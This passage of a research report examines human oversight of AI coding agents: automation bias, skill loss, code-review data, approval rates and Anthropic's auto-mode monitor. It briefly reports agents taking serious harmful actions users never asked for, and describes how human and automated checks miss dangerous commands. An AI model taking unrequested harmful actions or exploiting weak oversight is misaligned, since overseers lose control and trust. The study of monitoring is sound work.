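Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reduced both kinds of error among students by holding them responsible for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so an employer who holds an engineer accountable cannot rely on her memory of what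 she checked.

A stronger remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but it also loses most of the time the AI would have saved. Suppose the engineer needs 20 minutes to judge a change by herself and 8 to review the checker's verdict on it. In an eight-hour day she can review 60 verdicts, but at most 24 if she has to judge each change first. In return, the team gets a record of her independent judgments to compare with the checker's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method but mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

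Planted faults, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, are more useful for measuring review than for improving it. If the engineer catches 21 of 30 planted faults, her true catch rate for faults of that kind probably lies between 51% and 85%. At ten reviews a day, even this rough estimate takes three working days. Using planted faults to keep her alert would take even more time if one correct task is enough to undo the effect of a failure, because nearly every other change would then need a fault. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an employer could use the results to rate staff, which would give reviewers a reason to look for planted faults and neglect real ones.

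*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that praised the structure of the billing code would give the engineer nothing to check, but one stating that a £10 charge and a £10 refund leave a balance of £10 would let her see the fault in seconds. Explanations with checkable examples like this are among the few remedies that could both raise accuracy and save reviewing time, but they depend on the AI choosing a case that exposes its own mistake.

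Better-aimed checking may be another exception. After three tasks, participants in the coding experiment saw how well their solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the silent faults in that first round, and they fixed 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but more of the later checks addressed the requirements. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the gain, and one participant said that the results had made them suspect a trap. If the gain is real, a team could get more from its reviewers by showing them which faults they missed, though it would have to find those faults some other way.

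Most of the remedies that work raise accuracy by taking more of the reviewer's time, so she can review less output. A team can limit the extra time by keeping the slow methods for its riskiest changes, but changes with silent faults are hard to pick out because they look like sound work.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability can also decline over months or years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the situations the machine cannot, while taking away the daily practice that prepared them to do so. The first operators of an automated plant had once run it by hand. In a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), she worried that automated systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

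The best-known measurement with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

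The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, which could have left the doctors more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for a marker on the screen. Detection could then recover faster than if they had lost the skill. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI for several months could separate these explanations.

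In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate work to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder.

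The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that agents demand much more attention, because a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission partway through carrying out a plan. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the paper's evidence on skill comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The coding experiment does not settle the question either, since frequent users of agents were neither better nor worse at finding faults.

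Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers have not yet shown this, and that training on human preferences depends on the same raters whose judgment is in question. Loss of skill could make a company's reviewers redundant sooner than improvements in the AI alone would. In the earlier example, the engineer stopped improving accuracy once the checker's own accuracy passed about 93%. If loss of skill halved the share of errors she corrected and changed nothing else, that threshold would fall to about 87%.

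Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. This practice also takes time away from reviewing. If the engineer can check ten changes a day and spends a tenth of her time programming unaided, she can check only nine. If eight changes arrive each day, the queueing formula gives an average time from submission to approval of one day, up from half a day.

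## Field data on code review in software teams that use AI

Software provides the best field data on whether people limit human-AI systems, because each stage of the work leaves a dated record. A developer saves a small set of edits as a commit, groups commits into a pull request and, after approval, merges it into the shared code. The team periodically publishes a release, a numbered version that users can install. Services such as GitHub log who took each step and when, along with what reviewers wrote. If AI speeds up one stage and people hold up the next, the dates should show the delay, but the logs do not record how carefully anyone read the code.

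### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and put no limit on spending for AI coding tools. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

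Developers started using AI in different months, and He and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer starts in August and submits 30% more pull requests, while the comparison developers submit 10% more. The estimated effect of AI is then a gain of about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1). This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, the new users' output would have changed in the same way as the comparison group's. New users' output had been flat before they started, which supports the assumption, but developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

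Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the main estimate, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the gain reached 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods compared new users only with people who had not yet started. They gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but the 18% was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The records are therefore good evidence that AI raised output, but the exact size of its contribution is uncertain.

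People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance, but none of these checks measured the value of the extra code.

### How the company handled twice the load

By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

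The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without commenting, stayed at around half. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate how much the work changed. The table converts the percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

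| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed increased about ninefold. The number that received a written comment increased by two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Commenting therefore behaved like the fixed checking rate in the queueing model, increasing with the number of reviewers but not with the amount of work.

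Reviewers who approve a change silently may still have checked it carefully. The engineer at the online shop may read a change for twenty minutes and find nothing to say, and this company's reviewers had approved half of all changes silently even before the increase. AI reviewers may also have raised the small points that people used to write down. But changes had become larger, which should have given reviewers more to comment on. Reading times or planted faults could show how many silent approvals followed a real check, but the company's records contain neither.

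Waiting times are clearer evidence that review had become a limit. In data from He and colleagues, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to a peak of about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer pull requests went through careful human review, not because people had become faster at it. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

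So human review did become the limit, and the company relieved it by letting some changes skip human review. The queue for careful review stayed slow, as expected if human speed limits the combined human-AI system. But total output kept rising, because a slow reviewer delays only the changes that need her review. The limit came partly from the company's own rule about which changes needed a person, and the company could relax that rule much faster than it could train reviewers.

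After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and the comparison may partly reflect which work people gave to AI.

### What happened to quality

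The available measures show no sudden drop in quality after people did less code review, though quality should have fallen if human review had been catching many faults. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total.

Neither measure is very sensitive. A high merge rate means little once approval has become easier. The revert count includes only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. If the shop's engineer discovers that customers are wrongly combining discounts, she may well correct the rule with a new change, which would not count as a revert.

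Faults of that kind might show up as bug fixes, which at April 2026 levels of AI use had grown 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could have repaired new mistakes by AI or old ones that nobody had had time to fix. To distinguish the two, He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. They were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. The test is rough, because it does not check whether the fix touched the same files as the AI-written change.

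Problems that take longer to appear than a revert could still be building up. He et al. had no data on incidents, undetected defects or how hard the code had become to maintain. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study which found that code written by agents repeats more existing code, and creates more work for later, than code written by people. If such problems turn out to be small, much of the human review that the company dropped was adding little accuracy, but if they are large, later repairs will use up some of the time saved.

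The company had favourable conditions for AI, including many new code repositories. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in those repositories, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in repositories from before 2022. He et al. regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Results elsewhere suggest that automated review can't always replace human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that, among 3,109 pull requests, those reviewed only by AI were merged 45% of the time, against 68% for those reviewed only by people. Contributors also abandoned the AI-reviewed ones more often. Of 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging, 60% had received automated comments that were mostly noise. These figures don't prove that the AI reviewers caused the failures, since maintainers may have ignored changes they never wanted.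 Unwanted changes are less likely at the company, where employees work on assigned tasks.

### Whether other teams show the same pattern

The closest independent comparison comes from a much larger company. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers there and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who could compare with the time before AI, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% that it had become easier. For reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said they now did this more often and 19% less often. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush want an approval rather than a review.

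People who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers were the most likely to try it. Most users still said that it made their reviews better and faster. Both findings could be true if review speed grew less than the number of pull requests. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more eager to respond.

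The survey also supports a more favourable reading of silent approvals. About 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as design and purpose, and interviewees explained that AI now dealt with many small faults. A reviewer who leaves naming and formatting to a machine will write fewer comments but may pay just as much attention. However, 49% said they now more often met people who couldn't explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. Questions of purpose are harder to settle when the person who submitted the change can't explain it. Newman and colleagues found no clear increase in changes merged without review when somebody had wanted to review them, so this company may have stretched its reviewers more than it bypassed them.

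*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers open-source projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, though this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, mostly by automated means, the share was below 30%.

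By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. Multiplying comments per line by output suggests that the total number of human comments hardly grew while the amount of code nearly tripled. This calculation is rough because the figures describe different sets of changes, but it is consistent with the finding that the company's reviewers kept commenting on about three pull requests a month.

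Other data from GitHub seem to contradict the decline in human review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Two of these researchers also worked on the company study, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from a difference in the researchers' outlook. Early users may have tried agents on their own projects, where nobody else would have reviewed the code anyway, and established teams with review rules may have adopted agents later.

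Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's work also depends on how researchers classify a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it. She could count as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving her own. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who looked at the change was the one who had started the agent.

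Individual reviewers may become more lenient with agents' code even when every change still gets a review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that neither the calendar date nor the size of the changes explained the rise, which counts against the idea that the agents had improved. But it did not find the expected shift towards lower-effort language in the comments. Reviewers might also have learned which tasks an agent handles well, which would justify more approvals.

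Evidence that people comment less on each line of code is more consistent than evidence that they review fewer changes. The share of changes that a person looks at varies with a team's rules and with the definition of a reviewer. Vendors' figures add little. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, reported that review time rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). That increase could reflect longer waits or longer reading, which would affect accuracy quite differently.

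### From code to releases

The company's records end when code is merged, but users benefit only when software reaches them. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from lines of code to releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who did not. They used the second developer's output from a year earlier to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately. The main estimates compare each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, once the first burst of experimenting had passed, with that developer's earlier average.

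People often adopt a tool as they begin a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by an increase of about 23%. The bias was too small to explain most of the effect of AI agents.

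The study covers three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents carry out a task and return a pull request. The table gives the percentage increase at each stage. "Projects" means the number of separate repositories a developer worked on, not the number finished.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative |
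|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

In the paper's main result, which is cumulative, commits rose by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Interactive agents alone produced 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The paper gives the cumulative figures in its abstract and the figures for interactive agents in its conclusion, so a summary can easily mix the two sets by mistake. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, uses only the cumulative figures.

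The cumulative figures add up effects on different groups, including people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers increased its commits by 180%. Autonomous agents count towards commits but not towards releases, because they cannot publish a release themselves. Without them, the cumulative increases are 145% for commits and 30% for releases, which is still a wide gap. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of GitHub's interactive agent or Codex, perhaps because different kinds of developer chose each product.

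Demirer and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as evidence of weak links. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 from autocomplete alone, because that tool helps only with writing code. With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the formula is right, these agents must also have helped with later stages. The elasticity is therefore a better description of how developers worked with the tools of 2022 than of a lasting limit on what people and agents can ship.

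### Why releases rose less than code

A shortage of human review is only one possible reason for the gap, and the study did not measure how long anyone spent reviewing. With interactive agents, lines of code rose to 8.4 times their earlier level, pull requests to 1.65 times, and releases to 1.2 times. Most of the gap therefore arose before code reached a reviewer, and review can explain at most the difference between 1.65 and 1.2.

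Low-value code probably explains much of the earlier part of the decline. Agents tend to write long code, and a program with twice as many lines may be no more useful. Demirer and colleagues reply that autocomplete shows the same decline even though developers accept each suggestion, and that wordy code would not inflate the number of pull requests. The second reply is stronger, because developers can accept wordy suggestions too, but a pull request can also be of little use. If developers are building things that aren't worth releasing, the bottleneck is the planner's choice of what to build, and faster review would not help.

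Weak demand could have a similar effect. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the marketplaces studied, and the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Whether many of these apps were poor or good ones struggled to find an audience, their developers would have had little reason to publish frequent updates. This explanation works less well for established projects, which already have users waiting for improvements.

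Some of the gap may close with time. Releases rose gradually after developers adopted interactive agents, while the amount of code jumped at once. The estimates stop at 30 weeks, about seven months, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output was still growing after nine months of using AI. A project that began with an agent in the autumn of 2025 might not have had its first release before the data ended.

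Coordination is harder to separate from review. A release often needs several people to agree on its contents, test the parts together and write instructions, and one developer's agent does not speed up colleagues who have none. Many teams also release on a fixed schedule. If each monthly release contains twice as many improvements, users get more software but the number of releases stays the same. Demirer told Eastwood that the results reflect ways of working designed before AI, and he suggested smaller teams and more staff for the final stages. If he is right, companies could reduce the delay by reorganising, even if people work no faster.

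A company could test how much of the gap comes from review by giving randomly chosen teams more reviewers or automated approval and comparing what they release with what other teams release. The company with the doubling target did something similar when it let changes bypass its reviewers, and merged pull requests continued to rise. But it had no comparison group, and the data did not include its release records, so nobody knows whether its customers received more working software as a result.

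## Usage logs and surveys of people directing AI agents

Agent logs record each prompt, each action and each wait for an answer, so they show more about how an engineer spent the hours before submitting a pull request than the dates on it do. AI companies hold most of these logs, so the largest studies come from companies analysing their own products. These companies have a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the data. Interviews and surveys are smaller and rely on memory, but they cover decisions that logs do not record.

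### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues published a study of Anthropic's workforce. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, the researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for each kind of job, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' notes on job candidates, and interviews with 17 employees.

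The August ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour was an average for the whole company. In the research organisation it was 19 to 1. The researchers assumed a 40-hour working week; at 50 hours, the company-wide ratio would fall to 4.8 to 1. They counted the time agents spent generating text and using tools. They also added up the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, so six subagents running side by side for ten minutes count as an hour. Because the ratio measures running time, a faster model that did the same work would lower it. The ratio also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report.

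Output rose as well. Engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025, but the company had also tripled in size within a year. To separate AI's effect from that growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had started using agents regularly with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they started, though they had chosen when to start. The researchers also compared agent-written and hand-written code by the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Later deletions and reverts were equally common for both, but this comparison misses any fault that nobody had noticed.

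The main evidence that human attention limits these agents is that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article and Park's summary both give this as a share of all session time, although a one-line description of the article calls it a share of delays.

The share of interactive sessions that employees spent managing agents also rose, from 10% to 22%. This "meta-work" includes writing reusable instructions for agents, planning and reviewing on behalf of other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. The figures come from a classifier run on 2,000 one-line chat summaries. They are shares of sessions, although some news reports present them as shares of working time. If the engineer at the online shop spent Monday in one long session on gift cards and Tuesday in four short ones on a dashboard, meta-work would be 80% of her sessions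 but half her time.

Calendars measure time more directly. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the researchers suggest engineers now do more strategic work, which requires more conversation. If so, some of the time agents saved went into planning among people, which agents had not sped up.

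The study appeared when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market, possibly as soon as November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, quotes two critics. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that the report took the perspective of a company seeking investors and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute found "bottleneck" a strange choice of word. These objections are reasons for caution, but they do not identify an error in the figures. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, objects more specifically that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

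### When an idle agent is a loss

An agent waiting for an answer uses very little computing power, and AI companies usually charge for the text a model processes, so waiting costs almost nothing. Idle time alone is no reason to give an agent more work, just as an office doesn't need to print more because its printer is idle for most of the day. Suppose the engineer gives an agent twelve minutes of work in an hour and spends the other 48 talking to customers. The agent is idle 80% of the time, but the shop has lost nothing if it needed only those twelve minutes of work.

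A company may even want its agents to be idle. An engineer's time costs far more than an agent's, so it makes sense to start enough agents that one always has something ready for her, even if most are waiting at any given moment. The percentage of idle time would then be high because the company was making good use of the engineer's time, its scarcest resource.

Waiting causes a loss when it delays something the company needs. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, an agent that could fix a broken checkout may wait behind one waiting to rename a file, and a total for idle time counts both waits the same way.

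A better test is whether output rises when agents spend less time waiting for people. Claude Code used to ask for permission before many actions. In its newer "auto mode", an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the agent rarely has to stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted the mode submit about 25% more pull requests. This suggests approvals were holding up some work, but the evidence is weak because those who switched may already have been more productive or had more work that suited agents.

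### How much output people would have to read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They converted each token, the unit of text that a language model produces, into 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60).

The table uses Hochstein's report of the results, with the number of words worked out from the hours.

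| Department | Words per person per week | Hours to read them | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 180,000 | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 390,000 | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 645,000 | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 6,360,000 | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading all 6.36 million words at 250 words a minute would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, it would take slightly longer, 445 hours. Engineers' agents also write a lot of code, which people read more slowly than prose. The 6.36 million words correspond to about 8.5 million tokens. If these were all code, at ten tokens a line, a person reading 20 to 40 lines a minute would need about 350 to 710 hours.

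Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, which includes commands, notes to itself, messages to other agents and drafts it later replaces. If an agent tries three designs for a coupon page and keeps one, the engineer directing it can ignore the other two. She needs to see the final change, evidence that it works and any question the agent could not settle. Automated tests can check part of the rest.

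If even 5% of the output needed a person's attention, an engineer would spend 21 hours a week on it, more than half her working time, and she would depend on something else to select the right 5%. According to Hochstein, Anthropic's employees have tried using one agent to sort other agents' requests and one agent to review another's work. This leaves people with less to check, but they may never see a mistake that the sorting or reviewing agent misses.

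### Who makes the plans

The workforce study measured how much agents do, but not who decides what they do. Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of coding sessions found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude.

Claude took more actions per prompt when people left more of the decisions to it. Each prompt led to about eight actions in sessions where people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Letting the agent plan may therefore increase how much it does per prompt, although some tasks may just need less guidance.

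The count weights every decision equally, whether it concerns the name of a page or the rule for combining discounts. It also covers only interactive sessions, leaving out runs without a person present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. If people moved routine jobs into such runs, their share of all planning decisions could fall while their share in interactive sessions stayed at 70%.

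The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task. The rating depended on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who knew nothing about programming could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

An expert's prompt led to more actions than a novice's and to more text, about 3,200 words compared with 600. Much of this gap comes from differences in the tasks and the people. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the AI model, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale raised the number of actions by 9% and the amount of output by 13%. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

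Users with more expertise also had better results. Novices reached "verified success", which required evidence such as passing tests or saved work, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

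These results suggest that a person's judgment affects both how much work an agent does per instruction and whether the work succeeds. They do not establish the size of the effect, because language models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. If a session goes badly and Claude has to correct the user several times, the user will look less expert partly because of the failure.

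Anthropic's own hiring has moved in the same direction. The share of junior staff among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and managers now give more weight to judgment and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of the judgment it now values. Bainbridge saw a similar danger in automated plants, but here the next generation may never get the jobs they would have learned from.

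### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without approvals but also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Relatively new users stopped the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the person's messages.

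Experienced users thus moved from approving each action towards supervising the agent and stepping in when needed. Anthropic plausibly interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but an agent that works twice as long per turn also gives its user twice as much time to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, since they kept using the product.

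The median unattended run, or turn, lasted about 45 seconds. If each turn also took 45 seconds of the user's time, the rule of thumb for fan-out would allow one person to run only two agents. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because the increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that existing models could already work independently for longer than users let them. On this view, users' caution and habits limited how long agents worked, as did the agents' ability. Within the company, people intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

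Agents also stop on their own. In 35% of these stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, so in nearly half it needed the user to help plan the work. Claude asked for approval or confirmation in only 11% of the stops, so most would still occur even if approval were instant. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the study could not establish whether it asked at the right moments.

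Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of them. For the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks such as writing a compiler. On complex tasks, people may have checked the finished work instead of each step, but Anthropic could not tell because its records showed each action in isolation.

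### What an approval is worth

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's August report on auto mode. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were safe, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may look more closely at plans, or plans may need changing more often.

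To find out how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary request. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The table combines the published counts.

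| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. Adding a human approver would have increased protection by about half a percentage point, but the agent would have had to pause for every request.

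The testers also became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Laboratory research on vigilance and rare targets would predict this decline. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and someone whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. The published results also don't include how often auto mode blocked safe commands in this test, so they show which check caught more dangerous commands but not which made fewer mistakes overall.

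Data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or told Claude not to ask again about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At Nuro, which uses auto mode, research agents work overnight without a human approver and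 leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.

### What people report

Logs from a coding agent begin with the first prompt and usually end with the session, but people also supervise agents before and after. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving an agent a task, working out a plan with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Counts of approvals and interruptions mainly measure how developers watch the agent run. An engineer who never interrupts may be inattentive, or may have restricted what the agent can do beforehand.

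Some developers in the interviews saved time by treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Anthropic's coding analysis also accepted passing tests as evidence of success. Neither method would detect silent faults like those in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The three researchers all work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers, and they deliberately recruited heavy users in well-resourced organisations. The study therefore describes what some skilled people do but doesn't show how common each practice is.

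*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners who build agents about 86 deployed systems, in many industries besides software. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The builders named reliability as their biggest difficulty. The frequent human checks they chose may limit the speed of such systems, and faster models would not change that unless they were also more reliable.

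Self-reports are also the main source on what would have happened without AI. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done, such as optional dashboards and exploratory projects. A log would not show whether the company needed a dashboard. But a log can at least count what employees produced, while their estimate that AI had raised their productivity by 50% rests on their own impressions.

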